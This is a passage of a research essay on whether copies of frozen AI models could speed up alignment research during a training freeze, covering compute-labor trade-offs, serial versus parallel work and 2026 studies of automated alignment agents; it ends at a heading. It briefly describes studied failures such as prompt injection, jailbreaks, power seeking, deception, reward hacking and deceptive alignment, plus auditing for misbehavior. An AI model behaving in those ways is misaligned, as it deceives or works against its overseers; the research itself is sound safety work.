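The researchers disagreed about how much better the copies could use the chips. Copies could avoid bugs, watch every run and stop the ones that were failing. They could also avoid experiments that rest on a confused question, which some researchers count as a kind of bug. Researcher 3 thought running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible would make them ten times as fast, while researcher 5 expected a gain of 15% to 20%.

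Small experiments can be misleading because some methods work only on large models. One researcher gave the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2, so a team that tested it only on the smaller models might have abandoned it.

Five people from the interviewers' own network are a small and unrepresentative sample, and they were talking about research on capabilities. The scenario was also generous, since the copies didn't take any chips away from experiments. In practice, each copy would use chips that could run experiments, and a developer would face this trade-off throughout a freeze. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that, because of this trade-off, a company shouldn't run any AI researchers unless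 their ideas are better than the best human's. That goes too far, because a copy with ordinary ideas can still be worth its chips if it writes code or catches a bug before a long run.

### Greenblatt's slow company

Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks that abundant labor would speed up AI research more than many people expect. His argument starts from a company with much less labor than today's. He compares three imaginary companies, measuring compute in H100s, a type of Nvidia AI chip:

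| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their quality | Median at an AI company | Similar to today's staff after rapid hiring | Level of the world's 100 best |
| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp represents a company whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people, so a calendar year feels like 50 years to them. Chips seem slow to them, so the table lists only 200,000 chips for the company. SlowCorp represents a company whose staff are 50 times slower than ours. All three companies get the same total compute.

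Greenblatt guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's total output in a tenth of a year or less. If losing that much labor makes research at least ten times slower, then gaining a similar amount should make it at least ten times faster, unless today's companies happen to be exactly at the point where extra labor stops helping. His best guess is that AutomatedCorp would do research about 20 times as fast as NormalCorp.

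He supports the symmetry by imagining aliens who think 50 times slower than we do and whose best researchers are only as good as our median ones. They could argue that compute was their bottleneck and that researchers like ours would barely help them. We would think they were wrong, and we may be making the same mistake.

One objection is that today's companies are adapted to their present mix of labor and compute. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher and couldn't finish an ordinary frontier training run in a week. It would do terribly at first, but mostly because its methods were designed for different conditions. If AI research had always been short of people, researchers would have automated far more of the work and found ways to train models in a day. We should compare NormalCorp with a SlowCorp that has those methods, and it is very hard to guess how well that SlowCorp would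 do.

This weakens the argument for a 20-fold speed-up in the long run, but it worsens the outlook for a freeze. A developer that suddenly had hundreds of times as much labor for six months would be like the badly adapted SlowCorp, with methods designed for scarce labor.

Another objection is that today's balance may not be arbitrary. Researchers at AI companies ask for more compute, whereas the slow aliens might not, since they couldn't write the code to use what they already had. On this view, those requests are direct evidence that compute already limits us.

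Greenblatt's guess is closer to the interviews than it looks. He expects a 20-fold speed-up from AutomatedCorp, which has 50 times the staff at 50 times the speed, or 2,500 times the labor before counting its higher quality. Researcher 3 expected the same speed-up from 900 times the labor. A frozen model wouldn't match the world's hundred best researchers, so a 20-fold speed-up is probably too high for copies of today's models.

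### How well can labor replace experiments?

Economists express the disagreement as an elasticity of substitution, σ, like the one that Tadepalli uses for human and AI tasks. Here it measures how easily extra research labor can make up for a lack of experiments. With equal weights on labor *L* and experiment compute *K*, both measured relative to today, research output is

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

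At σ = 0.5, where they substitute poorly, this simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2KL}{K+L}$$

If labor rises 1,000-fold and experiment compute stays the same, output is 2 × 1,000/1,001, or about 2. A 10-fold rise in labor already gives 1.8. If experiment compute also triples alongside the 1,000-fold rise in labor, output rises to about 6. So once labor is abundant, output is nearly proportional to experiment compute.

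In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from changes in four AI companies' spending between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, and the companies bought far more of it per researcher. This suggests that computing and researchers are good substitutes, with an estimated σ of 2.58.

But models also grew, so each experiment near the scale of the largest models took more computing. The number of such experiments that a company can afford is roughly

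$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

where *x* allows for learning from smaller experiments. When Whitfill and Wu used this number in place of raw compute, σ came out at about zero. Labor would then be useless without more experiments.

| Labor | Experiment compute | Output at σ = 0 | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Unchanged | 1 | 1.8 | 4.6 |
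| 1,000 times | Unchanged | 1 | 2 | 330 |
| 1,000 times | 3 times | 3 | 6 | 340 |

The data are too limited to show which estimate is right. They consist of 27 yearly observations, and the companies' research compute is mostly a guess. The Information reported that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so Whitfill and Wu assumed the same ratio for every company and year. That assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the estimate near zero badly wrong.

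History provides some evidence that research labor and raw compute are not very poor substitutes. Since 2012, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by a factor of ten million or more, and research labor has grown by a much smaller factor. If each were nearly useless without the other, one of them should have become worthless by now, yet companies still pay a great deal for both. However, the number of near-frontier experiments has changed far less than raw compute, so this is only weak evidence against the estimate near zero.

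These figures also leave out duplicated work. Whitfill and Wu account for it by raising the combined output to the power λ, so at λ = 0.5 the gains of 2 and 6 shrink to 1.4 and 2.4.

### What a freeze would release

A freeze could allow more experiments because the developer would no longer use its chips to train a bigger model. At OpenAI's reported ratio for 2024, stopping frontier training would free three chips for every one already used for research. If the developer used two of every three freed chips for experiments and the third to run copies, experiment compute would triple.

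The case for giving chips to experiments is even stronger under the poor-substitution model. Suppose the freed chips could supply 1,000 times today's labor if they all ran copies. At σ = 0.5, using them all this way would only double output. The best split would give about 7% of the chips to copies, for around 70 times the labor, and would raise output about sevenfold. At σ = 2.58, all of the chips should run copies. A developer would want to know which value of σ is closer to the truth before planning a freeze around the largest possible AI workforce.

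A freeze would also stop the frontier from moving, so an experiment at a tenth of frontier scale would no longer get more expensive with every generation of models. Its cost would stay the same or fall, and every new chip would allow more experiments. But a cap on training runs would forbid the largest experiments, and a rule that reserved all compute for outside customers would free no chips for research.

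How much this matters depends on the project. The agents in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* used hundreds of GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one AI chip running for an hour). If ten thousand researcher-equivalents each used 300 GPU-hours a month, they would need only about 4,000 chips running continuously, which is few for a large developer. Much alignment work needs a similar amount of compute or less. Theory needs almost no experiment compute, and testing how an existing model behaves mainly requires running it. Fine-tuning a model to give it a known flaw takes more compute, but still far less than pretraining. One researcher Forethought interviewed thought that fine-tuning was limited more by talent than by compute, so extra copies could help a lot there.

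Other alignment questions are about pretraining itself, such as whether removing certain texts from the training data makes a model safer. Suppose each test needs 1% of the compute of a frontier run that took 100 days. Each test would then occupy all of that run's chips for a day, so a 180-day freeze would have room for 180 tests. With ten thousand researcher-equivalents, that is about one test for every 56 of them.

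## Which alignment research can be done in parallel, and which must be done in sequence?

Some alignment research would go no faster even if a developer had plenty of copies and chips. Ten thousand copies can read ten thousand transcripts at once, but they can't start on the second step of an argument until somebody has finished the first. The exponent λ averages over parallel and sequential work, so it doesn't show which projects a freeze would speed up.

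### Soares on serial time

In 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued that the bottleneck in alignment is work that must be done in sequence. He was responding to researchers who defended work that advances capability on the grounds that it advances alignment even more.

His toy model supposes that alignment research takes 1,000 person-years. Of these, 900 come in five-year pieces that people can work on in parallel, so 180 people could finish them in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, however many people work on them. If dangerously capable AI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if doing so gets all 900 person-years of parallel work done.

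Soares thinks that studying how an existing model behaves is easy to divide among many people, because they can make observations at the same time. He expects theory to be hard to divide. In his view, general relativity needed someone to spend years rebuilding the relevant concepts. Sometimes a field even has to wait for a new generation, trained in a slightly wrong framework but young enough to look for another. If alignment needs three such generations in turn, he doubts that any number of people could do it in five years.

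This supports a freeze more than it supports the extra labor. A freeze adds calendar time, which Soares considers the scarce resource, but the copies might use that time for the 900 person-years of work that were never the bottleneck.

One reply is that copies are fast. At Finnveden's estimate of 15 times human speed, a copy would do 25 years of work in 20 months, and at Greenblatt's 50 times it would take six months. That speed only helps if the copy can find new concepts, not just work quickly with existing ones. A fresh copy also starts with the same weights as the last one, and a freeze on weights would stop developers from training it in the new framework, so it wouldn't be equivalent to a new generation.

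Another reply is that much useful alignment work is empirical. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, argues that much of the field resembles ordinary science, where experiments show whether an idea works. He would automate that part first, then use it to help automate the conceptual part. Other critics of Soares point out that his historical examples come from mathematics and theoretical physics, while engineering is much easier to do in parallel. They also think rough practical methods that work on models of a given capability might be enough, if those models can help align the next ones.

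Soares's defenders answer that alignment isn't an engineering problem yet, because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle. They agree that once somebody has the right framework, a huge number of engineers could work on it in parallel. So how much of the work during a freeze can be done in parallel depends a lot on the goal, because making only the next generation of models safe takes less theory than settling how to align any future AI.

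A developer could also start many long efforts at once. A contributor to the discussion *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work* suggests a hundred or a thousand small teams, on the assumption that about 1% will pay off. If the teams' chances are independent, a hundred of them have a 63% chance of at least one success:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

This makes success more likely without making it come sooner. Because copies of the same model tend to reason alike, a hundred teams could all fail for the same reason.

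### The arithmetic of a project with a serial part

Take the time that one person would need for a whole project and divide it into three shares. A share *s* has to happen in order, a share *p* can be split among any number of workers, and a share *w* goes on waiting for things that don't speed up, such as training runs or human decisions. With *N* copies that each work *v* times as fast as a person,

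$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{w + \dfrac{s + p/N}{v}}, \qquad w + s + p = 1$$

When there is no waiting and work proceeds at human speed, this is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much adding processors speeds up a computation. The table assumes that 20% of the project must be done in sequence. In the rows with waiting, the share that can be done in parallel falls from 80% to 70%.

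| Copies | Time spent waiting | At human speed | At 15 times human speed | At 50 times human speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 1 | 15 | 50 |
| 10 | None | 3.6 | 54 | 179 |
| 10,000 | None | 5 | 75 | 250 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| 10 | 10% | 2.7 | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| 10,000 | 10% | 3.3 | 8.8 | 9.6 |

Ten thousand copies working at human speed finish only 5 times as fast as one person. A team of 100 people would finish 4.8 times as fast, so almost all of what the copies add to an existing field must come from their speed. At 15 times human speed, the same copies finish 75 times as fast as one person.

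Waiting removes most of that gain. If it takes up 10% of the original time, no amount of labor can speed up the project more than 10 times. Ten copies working at 15 times human speed would speed it up 8.5 times, and adding another 9,990 copies would raise this only to 8.8. Halving the wait to 5% would raise it to about 16. For a project that would take one person ten years, a 10% wait is a year, which is longer than a six-month freeze.

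Training runs are hard to shorten because speeding up AI researchers doesn't speed up chips. Greenblatt and Lifland's *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* illustrates this with AutomatedCorp, an imaginary company whose researchers work so fast that they experience 50 years in one calendar year. To match a run on 50,000 chips lasting five of those years, the company would have to use 2.5 million chips for a tenth of a calendar year, and some training runs can't be spread across that many chips.

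Human decisions are the other source of waiting. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a project as a series of decisions, of which a fixed share are so new that agents can't predict what people would want. In this model, a project twice as large needs twice as much human effort, however many agents work on it, although better agents reduce the effort per decision. Liang admits that this follows almost directly from assuming a fixed share, and thinks the most likely way around this limit is an agent that learns as it works. Under a freeze on weights, the agent would have to keep what it learns in its notes and context window.

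Long chains of steps are also prone to error. As Liang points out, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. Running the agent 15 times as fast makes the error happen sooner. To keep an 80% chance of no errors between checks, someone would have to check the work about every 22 steps, and each check adds to the wait if a person does it.

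*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested Amdahl's law on teams of one to five agents. Each team had 20 programming subtasks, and the researchers varied how many depended on one another. Under the law, five agents could work at most 3.6 times as fast as one when 18 subtasks were independent, 1.7 times as fast when ten formed a chain, and 1.2 times as fast when 16 were interdependent.

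Teams gained more on tasks that were easier to divide, and almost nothing on serial tasks. Even on the most divisible tasks, they fell short of the theoretical limit, although the researchers had assigned every subtask in advance. Two of the three models tested accounted for most of this shortfall, while teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed at about the limit.

Amdahl's law describes one project of fixed size. A developer could instead use the copies to run more projects, an alternative that Liang credits to Gustafson's law. The 10,000 copies could form a thousand teams of ten, each with its own project. If the copies worked at 15 times human speed and nobody had to wait, each project would finish 54 times as fast. This suits a field with many separate problems, but it doesn't help if the other 999 projects depend on the result of the first.

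### Audits in waves

Testing a model for misbehavior looks like ideal work for a crowd of copies. In September 2026, Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, compared a fully parallel version with one that has a serial part. Their basic unit is an audit, which goes like this:

1. An auditor agent reads a general description of the behavior to look for, and invents a scenario that might bring it out.
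2. The model under test gets a task in that scenario. Whenever it uses a tool, the auditor writes the response, so no real environment is needed.
3. A separate judge model reads the record and decides whether the behavior occurred.

In the parallel version, every audit is independent. If each has a chance *q* of finding the behavior, *n* audits find it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. The number needed for an 80% chance is

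$$n = \frac{\ln 0.2}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{1.6}{q}$$

A behavior that turns up in 1% of audits therefore takes about 160 audits to find. Success rates varied greatly among the four behaviors the researchers looked for, and the rarest accounted for most of the audits needed.

In the other version, the audits run in waves. Before each wave, a reviewer agent reads the records of the previous one and suggests new ideas for the auditors to try. All the learning is in the text the reviewer reads, so no weights change and even a strict freeze would permit it. For the rarest behavior, running the audits in waves took 2.2 times less compute to reach an 80% chance of finding it.

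In the 1% example, that would reduce 160 audits to about 73. If each audit takes an hour, the independent audits could all finish in an hour with enough chips, while waves of ten would take eight hours plus the reviewer's time. Eight hours is a negligible part of a freeze, so the waves are the better choice, and the developer can meanwhile use the spare chips to look for other behaviors.

The researchers call this a simple experiment, and they tried the waves on only one behavior in one model. The method also needs a description to start from, so more compute only makes it better at finding behavior that somebody has already thought of.

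### A search for financial predictors

Another study from September 2026 separates the strength of a model from the number of experiments it runs in sequence, though it isn't about alignment. In *From Search to Research*, Deng, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave agents 50 ideas for predicting which Chinese shares would do well. An agent turned each idea into a formula, then tested it on market data up to June 2024 and revised it, for ten rounds. A separate evaluator scored the formula after each round, partly on how well it predicted the following two years. The agents never saw those scores.

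All nine models improved with more rounds. The researchers also tested three of the models in the table on five independent searches of two rounds each, picking the best by its results on the earlier data.

| Model | Score after 3 rounds | Score after 10 rounds | Best of five 2-round searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.5 | 92.5 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 65.4 | 83.4 | 89.8 |
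| Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 73.0 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 37.4 | 56.0 | 61.6 |

Stronger models mostly had a better start. Among the eight models with a score on a general capability index, the index ranked them in the same order as their investment performance after three rounds (a rank correlation of 1.00). The index's correlation with improvement from round three to round ten was only 0.48, which could easily be chance with eight models. On the overall score, both the strongest and weakest models gained between 13 and 26 points.

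This is moderately good news for a freeze, because copies of an older model can make up some of the difference by running more experiments. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, for example, scored higher after ten rounds than Claude Opus 5 did after three. But the gains from extra rounds shrink. Claude Opus 5 gained 12 points in rounds four through six and 5 points in rounds seven through ten.

The early rounds also had a lasting effect. When GLM-5.3 did the first three rounds and the weaker Qwen3.7-Plus did the other seven, the final score was 76.4. In the opposite order it was 72.3, and GLM-5.3 working alone reached 92.7. The stronger model could not fully recover from a poor start. A developer might therefore use its best model, or its human researchers, to choose directions and have copies of a cheaper model continue the work.

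Learning from earlier attempts beat independent attempts in the audits but lost to them in the search for predictors. The two studies organized this learning differently. The long predictor search was a single line of revisions, which could get stuck improving a mediocre idea, while each wave of audits contained many attempts that the reviewer could compare before the next wave. Both results fit the earlier suggestion of keeping teams apart at first and comparing their results later.

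Compute can go toward continuing one copy's run or starting another afresh. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) finds that splitting a budget among several attempts helps only when each attempt still has enough compute to make progress. In *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026), however, most agents improved at first with longer runs, then leveled off or got worse. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) compares the two options across four benchmarks and finds that continuing a run was the better use of tokens up to a point, after which new independent runs gained more.

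Extra agents can replace time only at a steep price. *AIRA_2* (2026) models the score of a group of *N* AI research agents after a time *t* as

$$P = 100\,\frac{g}{g+1}, \qquad g = \alpha \log(\gamma t + 1)\,\log(\beta N + 1)$$

where α, β and γ are constants that depend on the system. If β and γ were both 1 and *t* were in hours, 99 agents could reach a certain score in nine hours. Reaching it in three hours would take about 2,100 agents, or 21 times as many for a third of the time.

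### Sorting alignment tasks

David Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, sorts alignment work into four categories by how soon AI will take it over:

- carrying out a specified experiment
- open-ended technical work with known methods
- turning a vague concern into a precise question
- judging which directions matter

The order roughly matches how easily the work can be split up, because many copies of an AI can start on a precisely specified task without waiting for one another. But a task that AI does well can still involve a long wait.

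| Task | Does it divide? | Why | What must happen in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching for misbehavior | Very well | Each scenario is a separate attempt | Learning from earlier attempts |
| Labeling a model's internal features | Very well | Copies can examine different features separately | Finding a method that extracts meaningful features |
| Replicating results | Well | Each paper is a separate job | Training runs within each replication |
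| Building tests | Well, after someone defines the target | Copies can write and try out many tests at once | Defining the property, then fixing tests that fail to measure it |
| Comparing training methods | Partly | Different methods can run side by side | Training, checking and choosing what to try next |
| Proving a general result | Partly | Copies can try several strategies and prove separate lemmas | Finding a strategy that works, and lemmas that rely on earlier ones |
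| Framing a new problem | Badly | Each attempt shows what was wrong with the last | Nearly all of it |

Features are patterns in a model's internal activity that researchers try to match with concepts, such as a city or a lie. A model can have millions of them, so many copies of an AI researcher can each study different ones. Africa distinguishes between running the software that extracts features, which is routine, and working out what a feature represents, which is more open-ended. Both tasks can still be divided well among copies.

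*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) compares training methods through a mix of sequential and parallel work. Four agents first write a survey of earlier methods. Five others then work in parallel, each choosing a method, writing it up, getting its code approved and training a model with it. A separate evaluator posts the results on a shared leaderboard, which every agent reads before its next attempt. The process runs for up to 48 hours.

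More agents would test more methods in each round of research, but they would not shorten a round. Anthropic describes this process as slow when humans do it, because a researcher has to propose a method, run it, and check that the fix carries over to new situations without damaging the model's general ability.

Framing is at the other extreme. One of Africa's examples is finding a definition precise enough to test for deceptive alignment, in which a model only pretends to share its developers' goals. A model can suggest 20 definitions in a minute, but somebody has to judge which one captures the worry, and people find conceptual work hard to judge. In March 2026, Africa expected AI to help with this by a factor of about two, with no dramatic change for 18 months. He considered framing the main bottleneck, and three of the five research agendas he discussed still lacked the right precise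 questions.

A good framing can turn serial work into parallel work. Once researchers have a definition and a test, thousands of AI copies can look for failures and try fixes. This is another reason for people to prepare well-defined problems before a freeze starts.

### Which areas might speed up first

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts the order in which ten areas of AI research will become ten times as fast. The author scored each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, combined his own judgments with those of three chatbots, and took a weighted average. A higher total means AI should speed up the area sooner. The table shows the totals and the two factors with the most weight.

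| Area | Kind | Clear feedback | Limited by labor more than compute | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent scaffolds | Capability | 7.5 | 6.6 | 7.4 |
| Training and inference efficiency | Capability | 9.1 | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Generating training data | Capability | 6.0 | 3.9 | 6.2 |
| Post-training | Capability | 7.4 | 4.4 | 6.2 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Safety | 3.6 | 7.6 | 5.9 |
| AI control (limiting the harm a misaligned model could do) | Safety | 4.4 | 8.1 | 5.8 |
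| Interpretability (studying a model's internal workings) | Safety | 3.9 | 7.9 | 5.5 |
| Pretraining methods | Capability | 7.5 | 2.1 | 5.4 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising models that outperform people) | Safety | 3.9 | 6.8 | 4.8 |
| Alignment theory | Safety | 1.4 | 10.0 | 4.0 |

Capability areas average 6.5 and safety areas 5.2, mainly because capability research has clearer feedback. The author spent about a week on the forecast and is unsure of the scores and weights. He also leaves out how easily the work can be done in parallel, which would probably widen the differences between the safety areas' scores. If this were an eighth factor with the same weight as feedback, and tests for dangerous capabilities scored 9 on it while theory scored 2, the gap between those two areas would grow from 1.9 points to about 3.

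Alignment theory has the lowest total score, even with full marks for needing almost no compute. Without that factor, it would average only 1.6. Theorists could have any number of copies of the frozen model during a freeze, but extra labor helps least in this area.

A commenter on the forecast thinks capability research will run into serial limits of its own. When a model can do tasks that take a week, testing whether a change has improved it takes much longer, while many alignment experiments still take minutes or hours. In the formula above, *w* would rise for capability research and stay low for much of alignment.

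The commenter makes an exception for efficiency work, which holds capability constant and so doesn't need the long tests. Efficiency has the second-highest total, after scaffolds, and both could keep improving under many definitions of a freeze.

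## What have AI research agents achieved when given more compute?

Estimates of what extra labor would achieve have so far come mostly from models, surveys and forecasts. In 2026, a few experiments came closer to a direct test by giving AI agents a research problem and days of computing. The agents did well when software could score each attempt, but much worse otherwise.

### Ten alignment failures

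Published in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* is the experiment that most resembles work under a freeze. The agents worked on alignment, and in the main experiments they all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, whose weights stayed the same throughout. Each run targeted one of ten failures:

| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth |
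| Jailbreaks | Complies with a harmful request wrapped in an adversarial prompt |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output |
| Power seeking | Takes secret or harmful actions for an advantage it doesn't need |
| Deception | Under pressure, states something it knows to be false |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that a supplied source doesn't support |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes |
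| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of success instead of doing what the user wants |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know |

Each run followed the process described in the previous section, with a literature survey and then up to 48 hours in which five agents tried out training methods and shared their results in a forum. Every attempt trained a small open-weight model of roughly 2 to 7 billion weights, using one chip for about 30 minutes. The evaluator then scored the trained model on three to five benchmarks for that failure. The score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

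$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{trained score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}}$$

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closed half the gap to 1.0. The evaluator combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so a poor result on any one benchmark pulled the combined score down sharply. For example, closing 50%, 50% and 2% of three gaps gives a combined score of 17%, compared with an ordinary average of 34%. The evaluator also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

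Scores rose over time on all ten failures. The leading methods also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. But in the sycophancy runs that the researchers used to test parts of their setup, the agents only partly mitigated the failure, closing between 17% and 29% of the gap.

The agents needed very little compute for experiments. They proposed 1,601 methods, and at half an hour each, training them all would take about 800 GPU-hours, or 33 days on one GPU. On problems like these, a shortage of chips for experiments would hardly limit research during a freeze.

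To compare the agents with people, the researchers collected 30 ideas from 28 AI safety researchers, who had an average of 2.5 years' experience in the field and had each written a paper on at least one of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after the agents had worked for an average of 6.4 hours. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a team of five cost about $128 for that time, compared with up to $1,200 for eight hours of a researcher paid $150 an hour. The $128 excludes the literature survey and the chips for training and testing.

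The comparison is uneven, as the researchers point out. The people could not revise an idea after submitting it, while the agents could change theirs after every result. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and part of that is luck. If every method were equally good and random noise had a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 150 would still score about 5 points above average. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability check, so the comparison there means little.

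More surprisingly, starting from human ideas didn't help. Thirty runs that each began from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. This is encouraging for a freeze, because people might not have to supply a direction for every project. But both sets of agents had read the same literature, so even those that chose their own direction had plenty of human ideas to draw on.

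Sharing results seemed to help more. The agents closed 23.3% of the gap on sycophancy with the forum and 17.1% without it. Removing the literature survey lowered the figure from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each condition was run only once, so chance could explain much of these differences.

The agents also converged on the same methods, as copies tend to do. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Yet scores kept rising while the variety of ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. Agents that explored more widely did no better. Duplication may therefore do less harm on problems where refining a known method is enough.

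The researchers also tried a much more capable target model. They had Claude Sonnet 5, which scores 156 on Epoch's index, write training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 158. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one brought the early Opus 4.8 to 65% on automated audits of all ten failures, while the released version scores 72% after Anthropic's full alignment training.

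A plan to use a freeze for alignment depends heavily on results like this, because the frozen models would have to help align a more capable successor. However, the two-point lead is small, about seven weeks of frontier progress at Epoch's recent rate. Sonnet 5 was also optimizing the audit scores directly, and the audits covered only those ten failures.

The study was limited to "well-characterized" failures, the term used in its title. People had already described these failures and built tests to measure them, so the agents always had a score to improve. They would have no such score for a failure that nobody has noticed or that is too rare to show up in tests.

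Even a known failure could take much longer to study if it appears only when a model works on its own for days. If each test took two days instead of a few minutes, 150 attempts would take five agents 60 days. The researchers expect such slow tests to make alignment progress slower than capability progress, where feedback is easier to get.

### More thinking from the same model

Those agents had plenty of time, but nobody varied how much reasoning they did. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a cleaner test of extra inference compute. It measures experimental taste, which is how well a model chooses experiments and interprets the results. The model under test only proposes experiments, and a second agent, the same in every run, writes the code and reports back. Each run can use up to 40 hours on a single H100.

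Most of the eight tasks are ordinary AI research, such as choosing pretraining data and fine-tuning models. The closest to alignment is making models resist adversarial prompts. For comparison, 24 human experts worked under the same conditions, with at least two on each task, and Jaffe and Sherburn kept the best human attempt at each.

Their main measure is the compute multiplier:

$$\text{compute multiplier} = \frac{\text{chip-hours the expert needs to reach score } s}{\text{chip-hours the model needs to reach score } s}$$

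Here *s* is the worse of the expert's and the model's final scores. If the expert takes 40 hours to reach their final score and the model reaches it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Because each run has only one chip, this means the model got the same result in half the time, and does not show that it could do so with half as many chips.

Jaffe and Sherburn tested Claude Opus 5 at low, medium and maximum thinking effort. For a fourth setting, they built a scaffold that made the model keep thinking after it started an experiment, until it had written 200,000 tokens or the experiment had finished. The model used the extra time to predict numerical results, list conditions for stopping an experiment early, and search the literature more widely.

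The multiplier rose with the number of tokens across the four settings. Forced thinking made Opus 5 about 1.38 times as efficient as it was at maximum effort, at a 53% higher total cost. The multiplier showed no sign of a plateau over this range, but the test used only six of the tasks and isn't enough to determine whether the gains are flattening. The 95% interval for the last step runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the additional thinking may have had no effect.

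If the 1.38 figure is right, extra thinking can make up for some of the progress lost to a freeze. With forced thinking, Opus 5 was statistically indistinguishable from its successor, Claude Opus 5.5, although Opus 5 cost 42% more to run. Where experiments are the bottleneck, the gain would help about as much as chips that ran 38% faster.

But since December 2025, frontier models' multipliers on these tasks have doubled every three months, so a factor of 1.38 amounts to only about 1.4 months of progress. If that trend continued, a six-month freeze would give up a fourfold gain.

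That rapid trend also overstates how much better the research has become, because once a model beats the expert's final score, its multiplier depends only on how soon it did so. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore compare the quality of the final results too, and on that measure models have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration.

A developer with months of computing time would care more about the second kind of progress. Newer models have an advantage here too. Claude Fable 5.1 was still improving its solution after 30 hours of chip time in 43% of its runs, compared with 21% for the older GPT-5.

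The models cost far less than humans. Opus 5.5, which had the highest multiplier (2.30), averaged $282 a run including chips, while a human attempt cost $9,123 on the same basis. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that agents could do considerably better with a human-sized budget, but their only evidence on the effect of more tokens is their test of forced thinking.

None of 540 submissions that models chose as their final answers contained a component new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the tasks may not require invention. Models were worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from noise. The strongest experts measured how much results varied between identical runs and ignored gains smaller than that variation, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

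### Research without a scorer

To test how much a clear score matters, Jaffe and Sherburn made versions of four tasks that hid the scoring method from the model. Opus 5's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither drop is statistically significant. The experts had the score when they set the baseline, so the models might compare better with people who also lacked it.

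Both models responded by building their own tests. Opus 5 often looked for public data that resembled what it expected the hidden test to contain. Opus 4.5 mostly held out part of its training data, and scores on that data often predicted the real score poorly.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The agents' ideas resembled the authors' own first approaches, and the agents may have lacked the judgment to see that these ideas weren't good enough. Running more copies with the same judgment would mainly produce more rejected work.

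Two cases are too few to establish a failure rate, since agents that produced acceptable research 30% of the time would still fail twice in a row about half the time. But the contrast with the alignment study is still notable. The agents could write and run the code in both settings, but did well only where they could use a benchmark to see which attempts had worked.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that over half of its agents' successful research tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had also needed human intervention. How much this limits a larger workforce of agents depends on how long each intervention takes.

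Suppose half of all tasks need 20 minutes of human intervention, and the average task would take a person six hours to complete. One person intervening for eight hours a day could support 48 tasks, which would otherwise take 288 hours of human work, or 36 researcher-days. Supporting 10,000 researcher-equivalents would therefore require about 280 people. If each intervention took an hour, the number would be more than 800. Neither figure includes time spent on tasks that fail or on reviewing finished work.

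### The pace of research at Anthropic

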